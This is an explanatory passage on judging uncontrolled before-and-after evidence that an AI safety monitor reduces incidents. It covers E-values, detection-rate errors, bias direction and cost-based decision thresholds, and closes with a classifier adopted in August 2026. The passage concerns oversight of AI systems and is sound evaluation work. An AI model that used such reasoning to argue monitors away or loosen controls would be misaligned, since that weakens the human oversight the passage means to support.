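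An E-value of 2.7 sounds reassuring, but it can mislead in a before-and-after study because a concurrent change often affects every run at once. The table shows what would explain the whole 40% fall:

| Share of runs with the riskier condition, before → after | How much riskier those runs must be |
|---|---|
| 100% → 0% | 1.7 times |
| 100% → 37% | 2.7 times |
| 50% → 10% | 3 times |
| 20% → 5% | 6.7 times |
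| 10% → 1% | 9 times |

The first row describes a company that replaces its model on the day it installs a monitor. To explain the result, the old model only has to be 1.7 times as risky as the new one, which is quite plausible. The last row describes a change in a small part of the workload, where the difference in risk would have to be much larger. An evaluator who knows what else changed can therefore learn more from the relevant row than from the E-value.

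The E-value doesn't cover errors in counting. A 40% drop in the probability of detecting an incident would also produce the whole fall in recorded incidents. Staff might notice a drop from 80% to 48%, but they probably wouldn't notice one from 20% to 12%. Fifty planted test incidents in each period would usually be too few to reveal the second drop.

A partial drop in detection explains part of the fall:

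actual ratio = recorded ratio × old detection probability / new detection probability

If detection drops from 50% to 40%, the actual ratio is 0.6 × 50/40 = 0.75, so incidents really fell by 25%.

Testing alternative explanations one at a time can make a result look stronger than it is. Suppose detection drops by 20%, a new model causes 15% fewer incidents, and regression to the mean accounts for a 12% fall. Each change is modest, but together they would reduce recorded incidents by about 40% (0.8 × 0.85 × 0.88 ≈ 0.6), even if the monitor had no effect.

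### When the errors work against the measure

Sometimes an evaluator can't measure an error but knows its direction. Guyatt and colleagues describe trials of the malaria drug primaquine in which doctors knew who was taking it. That knowledge would have made them more likely to blame the drug for a patient's symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the lack of blinding made the reassuring result more credible.

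An improvement in detection can strengthen a result in the same way. Suppose recorded incidents fall from 50 to 40 over the same number of runs, and tests with planted incidents show that the detection probability rose from 50% to at least 60%. Then about 100 incidents occurred before the monitor was introduced and at most 67 after it, so incidents actually fell by at least a third, compared with a recorded fall of a fifth. The company can conclude this without knowing exactly how much detection improved.

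This reasoning fails if another error works in the opposite direction. If the company installed the monitor after a bad month, there might have been 75 incidents in the later period even without it. The reduction attributable to the monitor would then be from 75 to 67, or 11%. An evaluator should therefore list every likely error with its direction before deciding that the true effect is larger than the recorded one.

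Knowing the direction of bias can also make an uncontrolled study fairly convincing evidence that a measure failed. As Epistemonikos' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* explains, if a study finds little effect even though all plausible biases would exaggerate it, an important effect is unlikely. Suppose a company buys a monitor after its worst month and switches to a better model in the same week. If incidents stay as high and detection hasn't improved, the monitor is probably doing very little.

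### How much proof does a decision need?

Berwick points out that the usual 5% significance level reflects a strong aversion to adopting something that doesn't work. That caution makes sense when change is risky and the current situation is acceptable. In a post for the Society of Hospital Medicine, one of the sceptics summarises the opposing view, which is that safety practices need less proof than drugs because the practices generally have low risks and costs.

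A little arithmetic shows when this is right. A measure is worth adopting if the probability that it works is higher than

loss if it doesn't work / (loss if it doesn't work + gain if it does)

Suppose a working monitor prevents $200,000 of damage a year. One version costs $20,000 and another costs $150,000. A third option is to replace human reviewers with the monitor, which saves $100,000 if the monitor is as good as they are and loses $900,000 overall if it isn't.

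| Decision | Gain if it works | Loss if it doesn't | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the cheap monitor | $180,000 | $20,000 | 10% |
| Add the expensive monitor | $50,000 | $150,000 | 75% |
| Replace the human reviewers | $100,000 | $900,000 | 90% |

Suppose the company gives the monitor a 30% chance of working. A working monitor has a 70% chance of being followed by a fall of at least 40%. A useless one would still be followed by such a fall 35% of the time, because the company bought it after a bad month and also changed its model. Seeing the fall raises the probability that the monitor works from 30% to 46%. That justifies the cheap monitor but neither of the other decisions.

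If the company had randomised its sessions, a useless monitor might have shown such a fall only 5% of the time. The same result would then raise the probability that the monitor works to 86%, which is enough to justify the expensive monitor but still not enough to justify replacing the reviewers.

People can easily underestimate the harm a measure could do when it seems low-risk. An ineffective monitor may make staff less careful or take the place of a better one. Drugs for cardiac arrest may also have seemed low-risk, because patients will usually die without help.

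Even a reversible decision may be hard to reverse in practice. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid Cycle Randomized Testing* notes that health systems routinely continue ineffective programmes for years because nobody has persuasive evidence that they are failing. A company that adopts a monitor on weak evidence should therefore set a date for a better test and decide in advance what result would make it stop using the monitor.

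Making a measure compulsory for everyone requires stronger evidence. NEJM Clinician reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made emergency teams mandatory in 2008 despite a lack of evidence that they improved survival. Once every hospital has a team, researchers can no longer compare hospitals with and without one.

The same incident record can justify adding one safeguard but not removing another. Anthropic had good reason to add its live classifier in August 2026 before anyone could show that it reduced incidents, because the possible harm was serious and the company could adjust the classifier later. Few or no incidents that autumn would be a reasonable argument for keeping it, but a much weaker one for reopening internet access during cybersecurity tests, because outside organisations would bear the damage if the classifier then failed.
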